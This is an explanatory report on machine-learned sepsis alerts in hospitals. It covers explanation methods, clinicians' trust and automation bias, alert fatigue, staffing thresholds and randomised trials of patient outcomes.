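*Prescribing a dose of transparency*, a study of explanations for heart specialists, describes two alternatives to SHAP. A counterfactual gives the smallest change in the inputs that would alter the prediction, such as "with a normal lactate, this patient's risk would be 4%." An anchor gives a rule, such as "the model flags patients whose lactate is above 4 and who take more than 25 breaths a minute." Both are easier to put into words than SHAP's list of points, but they still describe only the model, and a treatment that brings the lactate down to normal may lower the predicted risk without treating the infection.

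A screen can also show how uncertain the score is and what would make it less so. Suppose the patient's fast breathing is on record but nobody has measured her lactate. The model's 6% is then an average. If one in seven such patients has a high lactate, with a risk of 18%, and the rest have a risk of 4%:

(1/7) × 18% + (6/7) × 4% = 6%

The screen could show a risk range of 4% to 18% and suggest a lactate test. In *Rethinking Human-AI Collaboration in Complex Medical Decision Making*, Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2024) built a similar prototype called SepsisLab. It shows the current risk, a forecast for the coming hours and a range of uncertainty, and it suggests the missing laboratory tests that would reduce the uncertainty most.

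The design came from interviews with five doctors and a nurse who had used Epic's sepsis module and thought it useless, or even an intimidating competitor. Zhang and colleagues attribute this reaction to how doctors work. Doctors form hypotheses, order tests, revise the hypotheses and then decide, but Epic's alert addresses only the decision. Six clinicians who later tried the prototype said they would like to use it. This evidence is encouraging but weak, because the team had recruited its interviewees through personal contacts and the trial did not measure whether diagnoses improved.

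Suggested tests have drawbacks too. In the example, six of every seven blood samples would come back normal. Each order would also enter the record, where another model might treat it as a sign that a doctor suspected sepsis. A range based on missing results also doesn't account for the possibility that the model is wrong about this kind of patient. None of the 17 clinicians Schwartz and colleagues interviewed asked for a measure of certainty, but when the interviewer raised the idea, they said it would be useful.

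### Rudin's case for readable models

Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in 2019 that hospitals and courts should stop explaining black boxes and use models that people can read. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. An explanation of a black box is a simpler account of a complicated formula. If it matched the formula in every case, nobody would need the formula.
2. The explanation must therefore be wrong or incomplete for some patients, and the clinician can't tell which ones.
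3. When the inputs are meaningful measurements, such as blood pressure, a carefully built simple model is usually about as accurate as a complex one.
4. Errors in medicine can be very costly. Developers should therefore use a readable model unless they can show that none performs as well.

Shapley values add up exactly to the model's output, so a defender of SHAP could argue that they aren't an approximation in this sense. They can still be incomplete. The example patient's 8.5 and 6.5 points could also come from a model that simply adds the effects of the two inputs. In that model, her risk without the lactate result would be 9.5%, compared with 6% in the original. A doctor who sees only the points can't tell which model produced them.

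Rudin's claim about accuracy is harder to settle. The Sepsis Watch network at Duke and the complex model in Denmark both did only slightly better than much simpler methods. But eCART would have spared staff at Yale many of the alerts that NEWS produced. This doesn't refute the claim, because a committee chose the NEWS points by hand, and a readable model fitted to the Yale data might have done better. It does show that replacing a complex model with whatever simple score is already in use can give staff many more alerts to handle.

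A regression has a simple form, but nobody could check one with 700 coefficients at the bedside. The term "interpretable" is also now used loosely. *Interpretable detection of left ventricular hypertrophy using commercial ECG features* cites Rudin in support of a model whose predictions it explains with SHAP, one of the after-the-fact methods that she argues against relying on.

### The argument that explanations give false hope

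Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam also criticised explanations, in a 2021 article in The Lancet Digital Health, but they drew a different conclusion. They argued that current methods give false hope to anyone who wants reassurance about a particular patient:

1. To justify relying on a prediction, an explanation must help the clinician tell whether that prediction is right.
2. Current methods show which inputs or parts of an image mattered, but not whether the model used them sensibly. The clinician has to fill that gap, and tends to assume that the model saw what a doctor would have seen.
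3. The explanations have errors of their own, which developers seldom measure.
4. An explanation therefore can't justify trust in an individual decision. Hospitals should rely on thorough testing in many groups of patients, and keep explanations for finding faults in the model.

Most doctors would accept a high lactate as a reason to suspect sepsis, so seeing it at the top of the list of factors behind a score makes the alert more convincing. But lactate would also top the list for a patient who has just had a seizure, and that alert would probably be wrong.

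Explanations do sometimes expose a wrong prediction, as with the mistyped pulse, so the argument is too strong if it means that they never help. But data errors may account for only a small share of false alarms. Another objection is that testing has a similar limit. A hospital may know that 14% of its alerts are right, but a doctor can't tell from that figure whether the alert for the patient in bed 12 is one of them. Ghassemi and her co-authors could accept this, since they claim only that explanations don't show whether a particular prediction is right either. Experiments can test whether clinicians can in fact use explanations to spot bad predictions.

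### Experiments with clinicians

Clinicians like explanations and can learn to read them. Watson, Staples and colleagues (2026), in *Interpretability of an FDA-authorized AI/ML sepsis diagnostic tool improved by SHAP values*, showed the tool's screen to 15 nurses and 15 doctors or other prescribers, with and without interventional SHAP values. Each clinician assessed eight real cases. They read the values correctly in 235 of 240 assessments and said every time that the values helped them understand how the algorithm reached its result. All 30 preferred the screen with the explanation. The study did not test whether they made better decisions or whether they could spot a wrong score.

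A larger sepsis experiment did measure decisions, but it varied the form of the advice, not the explanation. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions*, Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues (2026) asked 228 American critical care physicians to choose fluids and blood pressure drugs for up to six difficult cases each. Five sepsis experts had already rated every possible choice. The AI system had done well on past patients overall but tended to give poor advice in complex cases like these. Each physician received one randomly chosen type of advice and decided one case without advice.

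| What the physicians saw | Optimal choices | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| No advice | 47.1% | |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

No type of advice differed significantly from no advice, but a single recommendation did significantly better than advice on which options to avoid. The team had expected the less direct formats to protect physicians from bad advice, but physicians who saw a single poor recommendation often chose a treatment close to it that the experts rated more highly. Several said the advice had made them think harder about the patient. Some who saw several options found choosing between them frustrating. Sivaraman and colleagues suggest that the extra information took attention away from the patient. A detailed explanation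 could do the same, though they did not test one.

The best-known test of explanations for a faulty model's predictions concerns acute respiratory failure, a common form of deterioration. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* describes the experiment, published by Sarah Jabbour and colleagues in 2023. They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants written cases with chest X-rays. The clinicians judged how likely it was that pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease had caused the respiratory failure. They saw two cases without AI, then six with a model's predictions. The researchers had deliberately biased the model in three of those six. About half of the clinicians also saw explanations based on the X-ray image.

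| | Change in accuracy from the 73.0% baseline |
|---|---|
| Normal model, no explanation | +2.9 points |
| Normal model with explanation | +4.4 points |
| Biased model, no explanation | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with explanation | −9.1 points |

Explanations recovered only 2.3 of the points of accuracy that clinicians lost to the biased model (confidence interval −2.7 to 7.2), so they may have helped somewhat or not at all. They did not restore the accuracy clinicians had without AI. Jabbour said clinicians have to understand both the explanation and what it is meant to communicate. The result may not fully apply to sepsis scores, because a highlighted area on an X-ray is harder to interpret than a list naming lactate and breathing rate.

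In August 2026, Nature Medicine published a study in which primary care physicians and members of the public assessed images of skin. According to HospiMedica's *New Study Highlights Benefits and Risks of AI Explanations in Clinical Diagnosis*, a language model's explanations were especially persuasive, even when the model was wrong, and people often found vague reasons more convincing. Clinicians resisted wrong advice better than the public did, and performed best when they saw only the prediction. However, Digital Health Insights' *When AI explains itself, does it help or hurt clinical decision-making?* (2026) reports that the difference in physicians' accuracy was not statistically significant, and that their confidence matched their accuracy better when they saw explanations. People also relied more on the AI if they saw the explanation before forming their own opinion. A hospital could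 apply this to sepsis alerts by asking the doctor for a brief assessment before showing the contributing factors, though this would take some time.

All of these experiments used written cases, images or prepared screens, not patients on a busy ward. Nagendran, Festor and Faisal (2024) point out that few studies of explanations have observed physicians in realistic conditions.

### Testing the model's behaviour directly

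Researchers can also test a model without explaining its scores, by changing a patient's data and checking whether the score responds. Pias, Afrose and colleagues (2025) did this in *Low responsiveness of machine learning models to critical or deteriorating health conditions*, using models that predict death in hospital from 48 hours of intensive care data. They took records of patients who had survived with healthy readings and moved one or more vital signs into a dangerous range. They also created 12 cases in which the patient's condition worsened over the 48 hours. A model passed if it rated the altered patient as high-risk.

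| Model | One abnormal vital sign | Several abnormal vital signs | Worsening patients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 37.7% | 6.2% | 4 of 12 |
| Recurrent neural network | 37.8% | 45.7% | 8 of 12 |
| Recurrent network that processes each measurement separately first | 22.4% | 69.3% | 4 of 12 |

On average, the three models detected 44% of the worsening patients. The recurrent network did not respond to very slow breathing or low oxygen. Resampling and reweighting, two common ways of giving the rare deaths more weight in training, did not solve the problem. The transformer, a newer type of network, responded to more of the abnormal readings but still missed very slow breathing and high fever.

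One weakness of logistic regression is that a single coefficient can make the risk rise as breathing gets faster or as it gets slower, but not both. When Pias and colleagues made six vital signs dangerously high at once, the regression's predicted risk fell in every case. A reader could in principle spot such a fault in the coefficients, which supports Rudin's preference for simple formulas. But this regression used 714 features, far too many for a clinician to check.

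The percentages don't estimate how often a hospital's software would miss a sick patient. The tests used research models rather than commercial products, and the team used an algorithm to make the 12 worsening cases difficult. The tests also treated death as the correct prediction for every altered patient. Two doctors reviewed 18 cases, and the team labelled the rest from published ranges. A real patient with one abnormal reading and otherwise perfect health might well survive with treatment, so a low predicted risk is not always a mistake. A model is much harder to defend if its predicted risk falls when six vital signs become dangerously abnormal.

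Pias and colleagues also found that a standard ranking of inputs could hide these faults. Temperature and glucose ranked among the recurrent network's most important inputs, but the network barely responded to a high fever or an abnormal glucose level. A clinician who saw temperature near the top of such a list might reasonably assume the network would respond to a fever.

A hospital can run this kind of test without knowing the formula, as long as the vendor lets it submit altered copies of patient records. The factors behind a patient's current score would not show whether the score would rise if the patient's breathing slowed to six breaths a minute, but staff could find out by changing the breathing rate in a copy of the record.

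## How clinicians respond to a score they cannot inspect

Sandhu reports that emergency physicians at Duke sometimes responded to Sepsis Watch warnings they did not believe by watching the patient more closely or ordering tests sooner. They relied on the warnings without trusting them. Trust is the belief that the software is accurate and suited to its job, while reliance is doing something because of the score. A nurse may also follow an alert she disbelieves because hospital rules require it, and a doctor may believe an alert but do nothing because he has already given antibiotics.

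A hospital wants appropriate reliance, in which staff act on the score when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. Sandhu therefore recommends optimising trust instead of maximising it, so that clinicians stay somewhat sceptical. Reliance can go wrong through automation bias, in which staff accept the software's output over their own observations or stop looking because it has raised no alert. It can also go wrong through alert fatigue, in which staff have seen so many false or redundant alerts that they respond late or not at all, even to correct ones.

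### When an alert repeats what the doctor knows

Suppose a doctor has seen a patient's fever and high lactate and puts the probability of sepsis at 20%. Then an alert arrives. Among patients in general, those with sepsis set off this alert five times as often as those without it, so it multiplies the odds by 5. If the alert were independent of the fever and the lactate, the doctor could calculate:

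odds before the alert = 0.20 / 0.80 = 0.25

odds after the alert = 0.25 × 5 = 1.25

probability = 1.25 / 2.25 = 56%

A clinician who puts a patient's chance of sepsis at 20% might order more tests first, while at 56% she would probably start antibiotics. But if the score rose only because of the fever and lactate she has already considered, her estimate should stay near 20%, because moving to 56% would count the same evidence twice. Without seeing the score's inputs, she can't tell whether it reflects anything new.

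Many alerts fall somewhere in between. The doctor needs to know how often the alert goes off in patients who already have a fever and a high lactate:

multiplier = P(alert | sepsis, fever, high lactate) / P(alert | no sepsis, fever, high lactate)

| Alert rate in such patients with sepsis | Alert rate in such patients without sepsis | Multiplier | Probability after the alert |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 95% | 1 | 20% |
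| 80% | 40% | 2 | 33% |
| 75% | 15% | 5 | 56% |

A hospital's overall sensitivity and specificity don't give this multiplier. For patients who already look ill, it is probably smaller than the general multiplier, because ESM v2 was much worse at ranking the most urgent emergency patients than the less urgent ones. A doctor who assumes that every alert repeats what she already knows makes the opposite mistake, and will ignore an alert triggered by a two-day fall in platelets that she hadn't noticed.

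Clinicians can also double-count evidence when they talk to each other. The CONCERN score partly reflects how worried the nurses are. One nurse told Schwartz and colleagues that she could cite a red score as evidence that a patient needed intervention. A doctor who hears that the nurse is worried and the score is red may think these are two independent reasons for concern, although the nurse's worry may have caused the red score.

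Clinicians in the same interviews trusted CONCERN more when its score matched their own impression of the patient. This is a natural way to judge a colleague, but it favours a model that reproduces the clinician's own judgment and so adds little information.

### How far a list of factors helps

TREWS gives its users some of the missing information. *Human–machine teaming is key to AI adoption* (Henry, Kornfield and colleagues, 2022) describes a page that lists the measurements in the model and stars the most important ones. The software chooses these by replacing each value with the population average and measuring how much the predicted risk changes, but the page doesn't show the size of the change.

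If the only stars are beside temperature and lactate, the doctor in the example can leave her estimate near 20%. If a low platelet count also has a star, she has learned something, but she doesn't know how much weight to give it. If the platelets account for a factor of 1.5 out of the total of 5, her odds should rise to 0.375, a probability of 27%. If they account for a factor of 3, the probability should be 43%. The stars look the same in both cases. Exact numbers would help only partly, because a low platelet count may reflect the same severe illness as the lactate.

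A list is therefore most useful for pointing the doctor to findings she has missed. She can look up the platelet count, judge it as she would any other result, and then disregard the score. But she has to open the list first, and many clinicians don't. Henry and colleagues found that TREWS users had little time to explore which inputs mattered. Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians for the SepsisLab prototype, and only one knew that Epic's module gave a percentage for each factor.

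### Trust without understanding

Henry and colleagues interviewed 13 physicians and 7 nurses at a 285-bed community hospital who had all used TREWS for at least six months. None fully understood how the model worked. Some thought it checked readings against fixed limits, as the hospital's previous alert had done. The clinicians were not much troubled by their limited understanding, and did not expect knowing the logic behind a particular score to change their decisions.

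Clinicians judged TREWS by its results. They noticed which kinds of patients it flagged, listened to colleagues who recommended it, and asked whether the developers had tested it on patients like theirs. TREWS also compared well with the old alert, which was based on the SIRS criteria. One physician complained that the old alert kept prompting doctors to order another lactate test even after a doctor had recorded that the patient did not have sepsis.

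The developers had also delayed the alerts, at the clinicians' request, until there was a sign of organ dysfunction that a doctor could verify. This made the alerts easier to believe, but it also meant that the doctor might already have seen the sign when the alert arrived.

Smith reports in *What it takes for doctors to trust AI-triggered sepsis alerts* that Kathleen Blake, an adviser to the American Medical Association, attributed the popularity of TREWS to its list of factors, which she said had opened the black box. The interviews, by contrast, suggest that the list mattered less than experience and endorsement. Neither view is based on a comparison of TREWS with and without the list. A team that included developers of TREWS conducted the interviews, all at one hospital.

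Records of what doctors did are more informative than their opinions. A follow-up study covered two years at five Johns Hopkins hospitals, where TREWS flagged 31,591 patient stays. Henry and colleagues report that clinicians entered an evaluation for 89% of these alerts. For 73% of all the alerts, they did so within three hours. Users of most such systems respond to only 6% to 45% of alerts, unless the hospital employs dedicated staff. The follow-up study also compared the doctors' answers with criteria that researchers applied afterwards:

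| Doctor's answer | Met the sepsis criteria | Did not meet them | Share with sepsis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confirmed sepsis | 5,388 | 5,256 | 51% |
| Did not confirm it | About 2,200 | About 15,400 | 13% |

About 27% of evaluated patients had sepsis, so the doctors sorted the alerts fairly well. Still, they failed to confirm 29% of the true cases and confirmed more than 5,000 alerts for patients who did not meet the sepsis criteria. Automation bias may explain some of these confirmations. In other cases, the criteria may have missed real sepsis, or early treatment may have prevented sepsis.

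Emergency doctors and doctors who had recently answered another alert were the most likely to respond in time. Among patients with sepsis, doctors were more likely to dismiss the alert when the patient was younger or lacked the typical signs, or when the alert came in the evening or at night. The software could add most to a doctor's own observations when the typical signs are absent.

Smith reports that patients with sepsis had their first antibiotic order nearly two hours sooner if a doctor confirmed the alert within three hours. This doesn't show that the alert saved two hours, because doctors who already suspect sepsis are more likely both to confirm an alert and to order antibiotics promptly.

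### Alerts that staff learn to ignore

Zhang and colleagues interviewed six clinicians, all of whom had come to ignore Epic's sepsis module. An emergency physician estimated that it was three to four hours behind the staff. Alerts sometimes came after doctors had diagnosed sepsis and ordered antibiotics, but the hospital still required someone to respond. Nurses could record that treatment had started or that they had told a physician, or they could silence the alert for 15 or 30 minutes, after which it returned. The emergency physician said that doctors in the department already had more than 20 interruptions an hour.

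The clinicians also didn't know what the score was for. One said that whether the risk was 10% or 90% might not change the decision, but that a reminder to consider sepsis would be welcome. Several found the score hard to interpret, because an obvious case could score lower than a doubtful one. Another clinician doubted that a more accurate model would make a difference if nobody understood how it worked.

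TREWS users said nearly the opposite about understanding the model, possibly because clinicians ask for explanations mostly when alerts seem late or wrong. TREWS also came with training and meetings where staff could ask for changes. One study had 20 people and the other had six, so it is hard to say which difference mattered most.

Duke had a problem with alert fatigue before it introduced Sepsis Watch. For certain high-risk patients, an older alert popped up more than 100 times a day, and Sendak and colleagues report that staff cancelled 86% of the notifications. Karin Molander, an emergency physician who chairs the Sepsis Alliance, told Scientific American that some clinicians turn off such alerts without acknowledging them.

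Doctors can have a practical reason to ignore alerts. If one alert in seven is right, as with ESM v2 at Tufts, a doctor who dismisses all of them will be right six times out of seven and save a lot of time, but any harm falls on the patients whose alerts were right. In the TREWS study, doctors were less likely to respond in time when there had been many alerts in the previous 24 hours.

### Evidence of automation bias

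There is less direct evidence that clinicians follow sepsis or deterioration alerts too readily. Sendak and colleagues thought that staff may have trusted Sepsis Watch too much at first, then adjusted with experience. One TREWS user had seen colleagues follow a tool's directions and stop assessing the patient. According to *Nurses vs. AI* in Becker's Hospital Review, Jeff Breslin, who trains nurses in Michigan, has noticed that newer nurses often trust an algorithm over their own observations.

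Schwartz and colleagues saw no tendency to over-rely on CONCERN among the 17 clinicians they interviewed, but many expected to rely on such scores more at night, when they look after more patients. One physician said this was because they knew the patients less well on night cover. This is reasonable, but a doctor who doesn't know the patient is also less able to spot a wrong score. In the TREWS records, however, doctors dismissed more true alerts at night, so what clinicians do when they are busy may differ from what they expect to do.

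Interviews are a poor way to detect automation bias, because people who have it may not notice it. The respiratory failure experiment in the previous section gives stronger evidence, since a deliberately biased model cut clinicians' accuracy by 11 points. But that experiment used written cases, and the clinicians were free to ignore the model's advice.

### Nurses told to act on alerts they doubted

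Hospital rules can require staff to act on an alert even when they disagree with it. Becker's Hospital Review summarises a 2023 Wall Street Journal report about Melissa Beebe, a cancer nurse at UC Davis Medical Center in California. An alert flagged one of her patients for sepsis. She was sure the alert was wrong and had not accounted for the patient's leukaemia. She drew blood anyway, which carried some risk of infection, and the test came back negative. She said she would have needed a doctor's approval to override the alert and could have faced discipline if she was wrong.

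The hospital disputed this, saying that its protocols were recommendations, that nurses should use their judgement and contact the physician, and that it would discipline a nurse only for blatantly breaking standards of care. Both accounts may be sincere, because nurses can feel bound by a policy that is written as a recommendation. The negative result doesn't prove that the test was a mistake, since people with leukaemia get serious infections easily.

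Scientific American's *AI enters the exam room* describes a case in Nevada in which a sepsis alert went off for an elderly woman with dangerously low blood pressure. The charge nurse told Adam Hart to start intravenous fluids, as the protocol required. Hart saw a dialysis catheter below the patient's collarbone and realised that her kidneys might not cope with the fluid, which could end up in her lungs. The charge nurse told him to go ahead because of the alert. He refused, and a doctor who overheard them stepped in.

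Scientific American reports that the doctor ordered dopamine, a drug that raises blood pressure without adding fluid, while Manila Bulletin's *As AI nurses reshape hospital care, human nurses are pushing back* reports that the doctor ordered a slow infusion of fluids. A hospital spokesperson would not discuss the case but said that AI supports the judgement of staff and does not supersede it.

The alert may have been correct, since low blood pressure is a sign of septic shock. The danger came from the standard treatment the hospital had attached to the alert. Hart needed to know about the patient's kidneys, and he found out by examining her. Showing him why the score was high would not have solved the problem.

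National Nurses United, a union, surveyed 1,042 registered nurses, and 24% said AI had prompted them to make choices they believed were not in patients' best interest, according to Becker's Hospital Review. Of these nurses, 17% said they could override the algorithm, 34% needed permission from a doctor or supervisor, and 31% could not override it. The question covered staffing as well as patient care, so the answers don't show how often sepsis alerts prompt such choices.

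Even fairly accurate alerts can take staff away from other patients. Elven Mitchell, an intensive care nurse at a Kaiser Permanente hospital in California, told Scientific American that about half of the alerts from a central monitoring team were false. That would be an excellent rate for a sepsis model, but hospital policy required bedside staff to evaluate every alert, and Mitchell said this pulled nurses away from patients already known to be at high risk. Kaiser said it tests its tools rigorously and leaves decisions to care teams.

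### Who receives the alert

A hospital can send alerts to the patient's own nurse or doctor, or to someone who checks them first. With TREWS, the treating clinician confirms sepsis, dismisses the alert or pauses it until there is more information. COMPOSER notifies emergency nurses, who can pass the warning to a physician. According to Fortune's *1 in 3 Americans who die in hospital had sepsis* (2024), COMPOSER sends no alert if another condition is a more likely explanation for the pattern. KQED reports that Kaiser's Advance Alert Monitor notifies a nursing team at 21 hospitals.

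Duke's Sepsis Watch nurses monitor the whole emergency department on a tablet and check a flagged patient's chart before phoning the emergency physician. If the physician agrees that sepsis is likely, the nurse checks that staff complete each step of treatment. If not, the nurse moves the patient to a list of screened patients. Only about 20% of warnings at the high-risk threshold were correct, so the nurses' screening spared physicians many pop-up alerts.

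Sandhu interviewed eight of the nurses and seven emergency physicians. The physicians said they were more likely to ignore a pop-up than a person. The nurses learned to group several patients into one call and to avoid calling just before a shift change. But calls still interrupted the physicians, and one found them especially unhelpful when they contained nothing new. This could happen with the calls that seemed to follow every blood culture order. A physician explained that doctors ordered a culture when they had some thought of infection but were not worried enough to start full sepsis treatment. If the order raised the score, the nurse was calling to warn of high risk partly because of a mild suspicion the physician already had.

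The arrangement also caused delays. Some nurses waited for more results until they felt confident enough to call, which used up part of the time an early prediction was meant to save. Reaching a physician who was busy with an emergency could take another hour or two. Nurses also could not easily correct a physician who was wrong. One nurse said she did not argue when a physician was unconcerned, because she was looking at a computer screen and had not seen the patient.

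Duke later dropped the requirement to call when the physician had already ruled out sepsis or started treatment, which removed the most obviously redundant calls. Several physicians also asked to hear about patients whose sepsis they had missed but the software had flagged. This feedback would help them more than a general accuracy figure, because it would show them when the software detects sepsis that they miss.

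### Setting the threshold for the staff available

Someone has to be free to see the patients the software flags. Chan, Han and colleagues studied this problem in *Deployment of AI-Assisted Interventions* (2026), using data from 85,160 patient encounters at eight NewYork-Presbyterian hospitals. The hospital group was considering a system that would put patients with a high Epic score on a watch list. A physician assistant, who covers about 200 patients per shift, would then check as many patients on the list as possible.

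In the simulation, the assistant tries to check 60% of flagged patients. Another clinician's request or some other prompt leads to checks on 10% of the rest. If there isn't time for every check, the patients to be seen are selected at random. Flagging more patients catches more sepsis cases but also lengthens the queue.

Chan and colleagues report that flagging the top 20% of scores catches 66% of coming sepsis cases, and flagging the top 40% catches 78%. The last two columns follow from their formula:

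| Patients flagged | Sepsis cases flagged | Checks needed | Sepsis cases seen, time for 20 checks | Sepsis cases seen, time for 60 checks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 of 200 | 66% | 40 | 22% | 43% |
| 80 of 200 | 78% | 60 | 16% | 49% |

The longer list is better when staff have time for 60 checks, but worse when they have time for only 20, because patients who don't need a check take places from those who do. In the simulations, staff using fixed thresholds like these reached up to 40% fewer sepsis cases than they did with the best threshold for the staff available.

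The best model can also depend on staffing. Epic's model had an AUROC of 0.826, against 0.806 for a boosted-tree model that the researchers trained. But when the assistant could see only 10 to 30 patients, they saw an average of 13% more sepsis cases in time with the boosted-tree model. It was better at identifying cases near the top of the list, where a hospital with few staff has to set its threshold.

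These are simulations, and the 60% and 10% are a clinician's estimates, not measurements. The calculation also assumes that staff respond to alerts at the same rate however many they get. Suppose doubling the number of flagged patients makes the assistant less willing to respond, and the response rate falls from 60% to 40%. Even with time for 60 checks, the longer list would then lead to timely checks for only 33% of sepsis cases, compared with 43% for the shorter one.

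## Whether using the scores improves patients' outcomes

An accurate alert helps a patient only if it arrives before staff recognise the illness, staff act on it, and treatment works better when started sooner. Suppose 100 patients develop sepsis, and 15 of them would die under ordinary care. The software flags 60 of them in time. Staff already suspect sepsis in 30 of those patients, and they act on the alerts for 20 of the other 30. If earlier treatment lowers the risk of death for those 20 patients from 15% to 12%, the software prevents 0.6 deaths, a 4% reduction in sepsis deaths. Even if staff had suspected none of the 60 cases and acted on every alert, deaths would fall by only 12%.

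In real hospitals, each of these steps fails for some patients. MetroHealth in Cleveland ran ESM v1 silently in its emergency department for nine months before using it. *Early Warning System for Timely Antibiotic Administration* (Tarabichi 2021) reports that the alert came before the first antibiotics only 53.6% of the time. The commentary *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient* reports that staff at another health system acknowledged only 13% of the model's alerts in 2023.

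### How each study design can mislead

To measure benefit, researchers have to estimate what would have happened to the same patients without the alerts. The table lists four ways to do this, from most to least reliable.

| Design | Comparison | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which patients or wards have visible alerts | Too few deaths; staff who treat both groups; patients who move between wards |
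| Stepped rollout | Wards or hospitals with alerts against those still waiting for them | Changes over time; differences between early and late adopters |
| Before-and-after study | Patients before the launch against patients after it | Anything else that changed, including who counts as a case |
| Comparison by response | Patients whose alerts staff answered quickly against the rest | Whatever made staff answer quickly |

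In one randomised trial of screens that displayed patients' risk over time, clinicians moved 11% of patients into or out of the beds with displays, often because those patients were sicker. The trial showed no improvement in its main outcome, but the moves had partly undone the randomisation.

In a stepped rollout, the order in which wards or hospitals start may be random or chosen by managers. If managers choose, the first hospitals to start may also have better computer systems or more rapid-response nurses.

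Before-and-after studies can show sepsis mortality falling even if no patient does better, because alerts can increase the number of recorded sepsis cases. Suppose 15 of 100 sepsis patients die before the launch. If 15 also die afterwards, but the alerts add ten mild cases who all survive, sepsis mortality falls from 15% to 13.6%. Tarabichi also notes that recorded sepsis mortality tends to fall over the years anyway, and that staff may perform better because someone is watching them.

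### Trials of machine-learned sepsis alerts

Shimabukuro, Barton and Feldman (2017), in *Effect of a machine learning-based severe sepsis prediction algorithm on patient survival*, tested an algorithm called InSight in an early randomised trial of 142 patients in two intensive care units at the University of California, San Francisco. The review *Utilizing Artificial Intelligence in Critical Care* reports that the average hospital stay was 10.3 days with the algorithm and 13 days without it, and that mortality was 9.0% with it and 21.3% without it.

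Those percentages represent 6 deaths among 67 patients and 16 among 75. The 95% confidence interval for the difference runs from about 1 to 24 percentage points, and one more death in the algorithm group would have made the interval include zero. Dascena, the company behind InSight, also sponsored the trial. But the trial's registration, *An algorithm driven sepsis prediction biomarker*, shows that the algorithm was compared with a sepsis detector already in the hospital's records, so the control group had alerts too.

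The MetroHealth trial tested ESM v1 in an emergency department for four months in 2019. The software calculated the score for every adult. When a score reached 5, the last digit of the patient's internal ID determined whether the software showed staff a flag or only recorded the alert. For patients with a visible flag, the software also notified a pharmacist.

| | Alert hidden (313 patients) | Alert shown (285 patients) | p-value |
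|---|---|---|---|
| Median time from arrival to antibiotics | 3.0 hours | 2.3 hours | 0.039 |
| Median days alive and out of hospital, out of 28 | 22.5 | 24.1 | 0.011 |
| Deaths within 28 days | 31 (9.9%) | 17 (6.0%) | 0.077 |

The p-value is the probability of a difference at least this large if the alerts had no effect. The difference in deaths could be due to chance, but the trial gives reasonable evidence of faster treatment and slightly shorter illness. Epic's nursing director says in Healthcare IT News' *Epic's director of nursing discusses new research* that the trial ended early because the new workflow was so effective. Trials that stop early for good results tend to overestimate the benefit.

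*Artificial Intelligence for Clinical Decision Support in Internal Medicine* (Taj, Osman and colleagues, 2026) rated the MetroHealth trial at low risk of bias, but marked down a different trial for assigning patients by record number, a method close to MetroHealth's. The method probably mattered little at MetroHealth, because the software enrolled patients automatically and staff couldn't choose whom to include. The two groups also shared staff, which is a greater concern. If a pharmacist hurried to prepare drugs for a patient with a visible flag, someone in the control group may have waited longer, which would widen the gap between the groups without making the department faster overall.

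The result is surprising given how badly ESM v1 predicted sepsis at Michigan before clinicians placed their first order. But the MetroHealth alert could help even when a doctor already suspected sepsis, because it also went to the pharmacist. The median time from alert to antibiotic order fell from 1.4 hours to 0.6, and the time from order to first dose fell from 0.7 hours to 0.4. A better prediction can't shorten the time from order to dose, since the doctor has already decided to treat. In Tarabichi's "score first" subgroup, the patients whose score crossed the threshold early enough to help, antibiotics came 0.9 hours sooner with the alert.

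Taj and colleagues describe a trial in a Thai emergency department that compared a machine-learned alert with a conventional rule-based one. Among 574 patients with sepsis, 68.4% received antibiotics within an hour with the machine-learned alert, against 60.1% with the rule-based alert. The median time fell by only four minutes, from 50 to 46. Such a small gain is unlikely to save many lives. *Electronic early notification of sepsis in hospitalized ward patients*, the protocol for a later trial, cites an analysis of 5,072 patients in which a 125-minute delay in antibiotics was significantly associated with death.

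Some randomised trials measure how accurately an algorithm predicts sepsis, not whether using it helps patients. In *Early prediction of sepsis in intensive care patients*, Sjövall and Persson (2022) randomised 305 Swedish patients to visible or hidden alerts. They hid the alerts from one group to see how well the algorithm predicted sepsis when nobody could respond to them, which avoids the altered outcomes described earlier.

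Taj and colleagues searched for studies published up to the end of May 2026 and included nine, none from that year. Their list is incomplete, omitting CONCERN and CHARTwatch, but no randomised trial of a sepsis or deterioration score from 2026 was found elsewhere either. The only randomised trial in their review with mortality as its main outcome used a different kind of data, electrocardiograms. Physicians in Taiwan received warnings from a neural network that used these to estimate patients' risk of death. Among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days in the warning group and 4.3% in the control group.

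### A large trial of a simple score

The largest randomised sepsis trial did not use machine learning. Yaseen Arabi and colleagues tested electronic alerts at five hospitals in Saudi Arabia, using the three qSOFA criteria of fast breathing, low blood pressure and altered mental state. The alert went off when a patient met two of them within 12 hours. Wards switched from hidden to visible alerts in a random order between October 2019 and July 2021. Critical Care Reviews, a site that appraises trials, gives these results for 60,055 admissions:

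| | Alerts visible | Alerts hidden | Adjusted effect (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death in hospital within 90 days | 3.2% | 3.1% | Relative risk 0.85 (0.77 to 0.93) |
| Admission to intensive care | 6.0% | 5.1% | Odds ratio 1.03 (0.94 to 1.13) |
| Emergency call for a collapsed patient | 1.0% | 0.6% | Odds ratio 1.24 (1.02 to 1.50) |
| New kidney replacement therapy | 4.5% | 3.6% | Odds ratio 1.20 (1.11 to 1.31) |
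| New *C. difficile* infection | 0.6% | 0.5% | Odds ratio 1.30 (1.03 to 1.65) |

HealthDay's *Electronic Sepsis Screening Reduces 90-Day In-Hospital Mortality* (2024) bases its headline on an adjusted result, a 15% reduction in mortality. The unadjusted death rates in the two groups were within a tenth of a percentage point of each other. The reduction appears only after a statistical model accounts for time and for differences between wards and patients.

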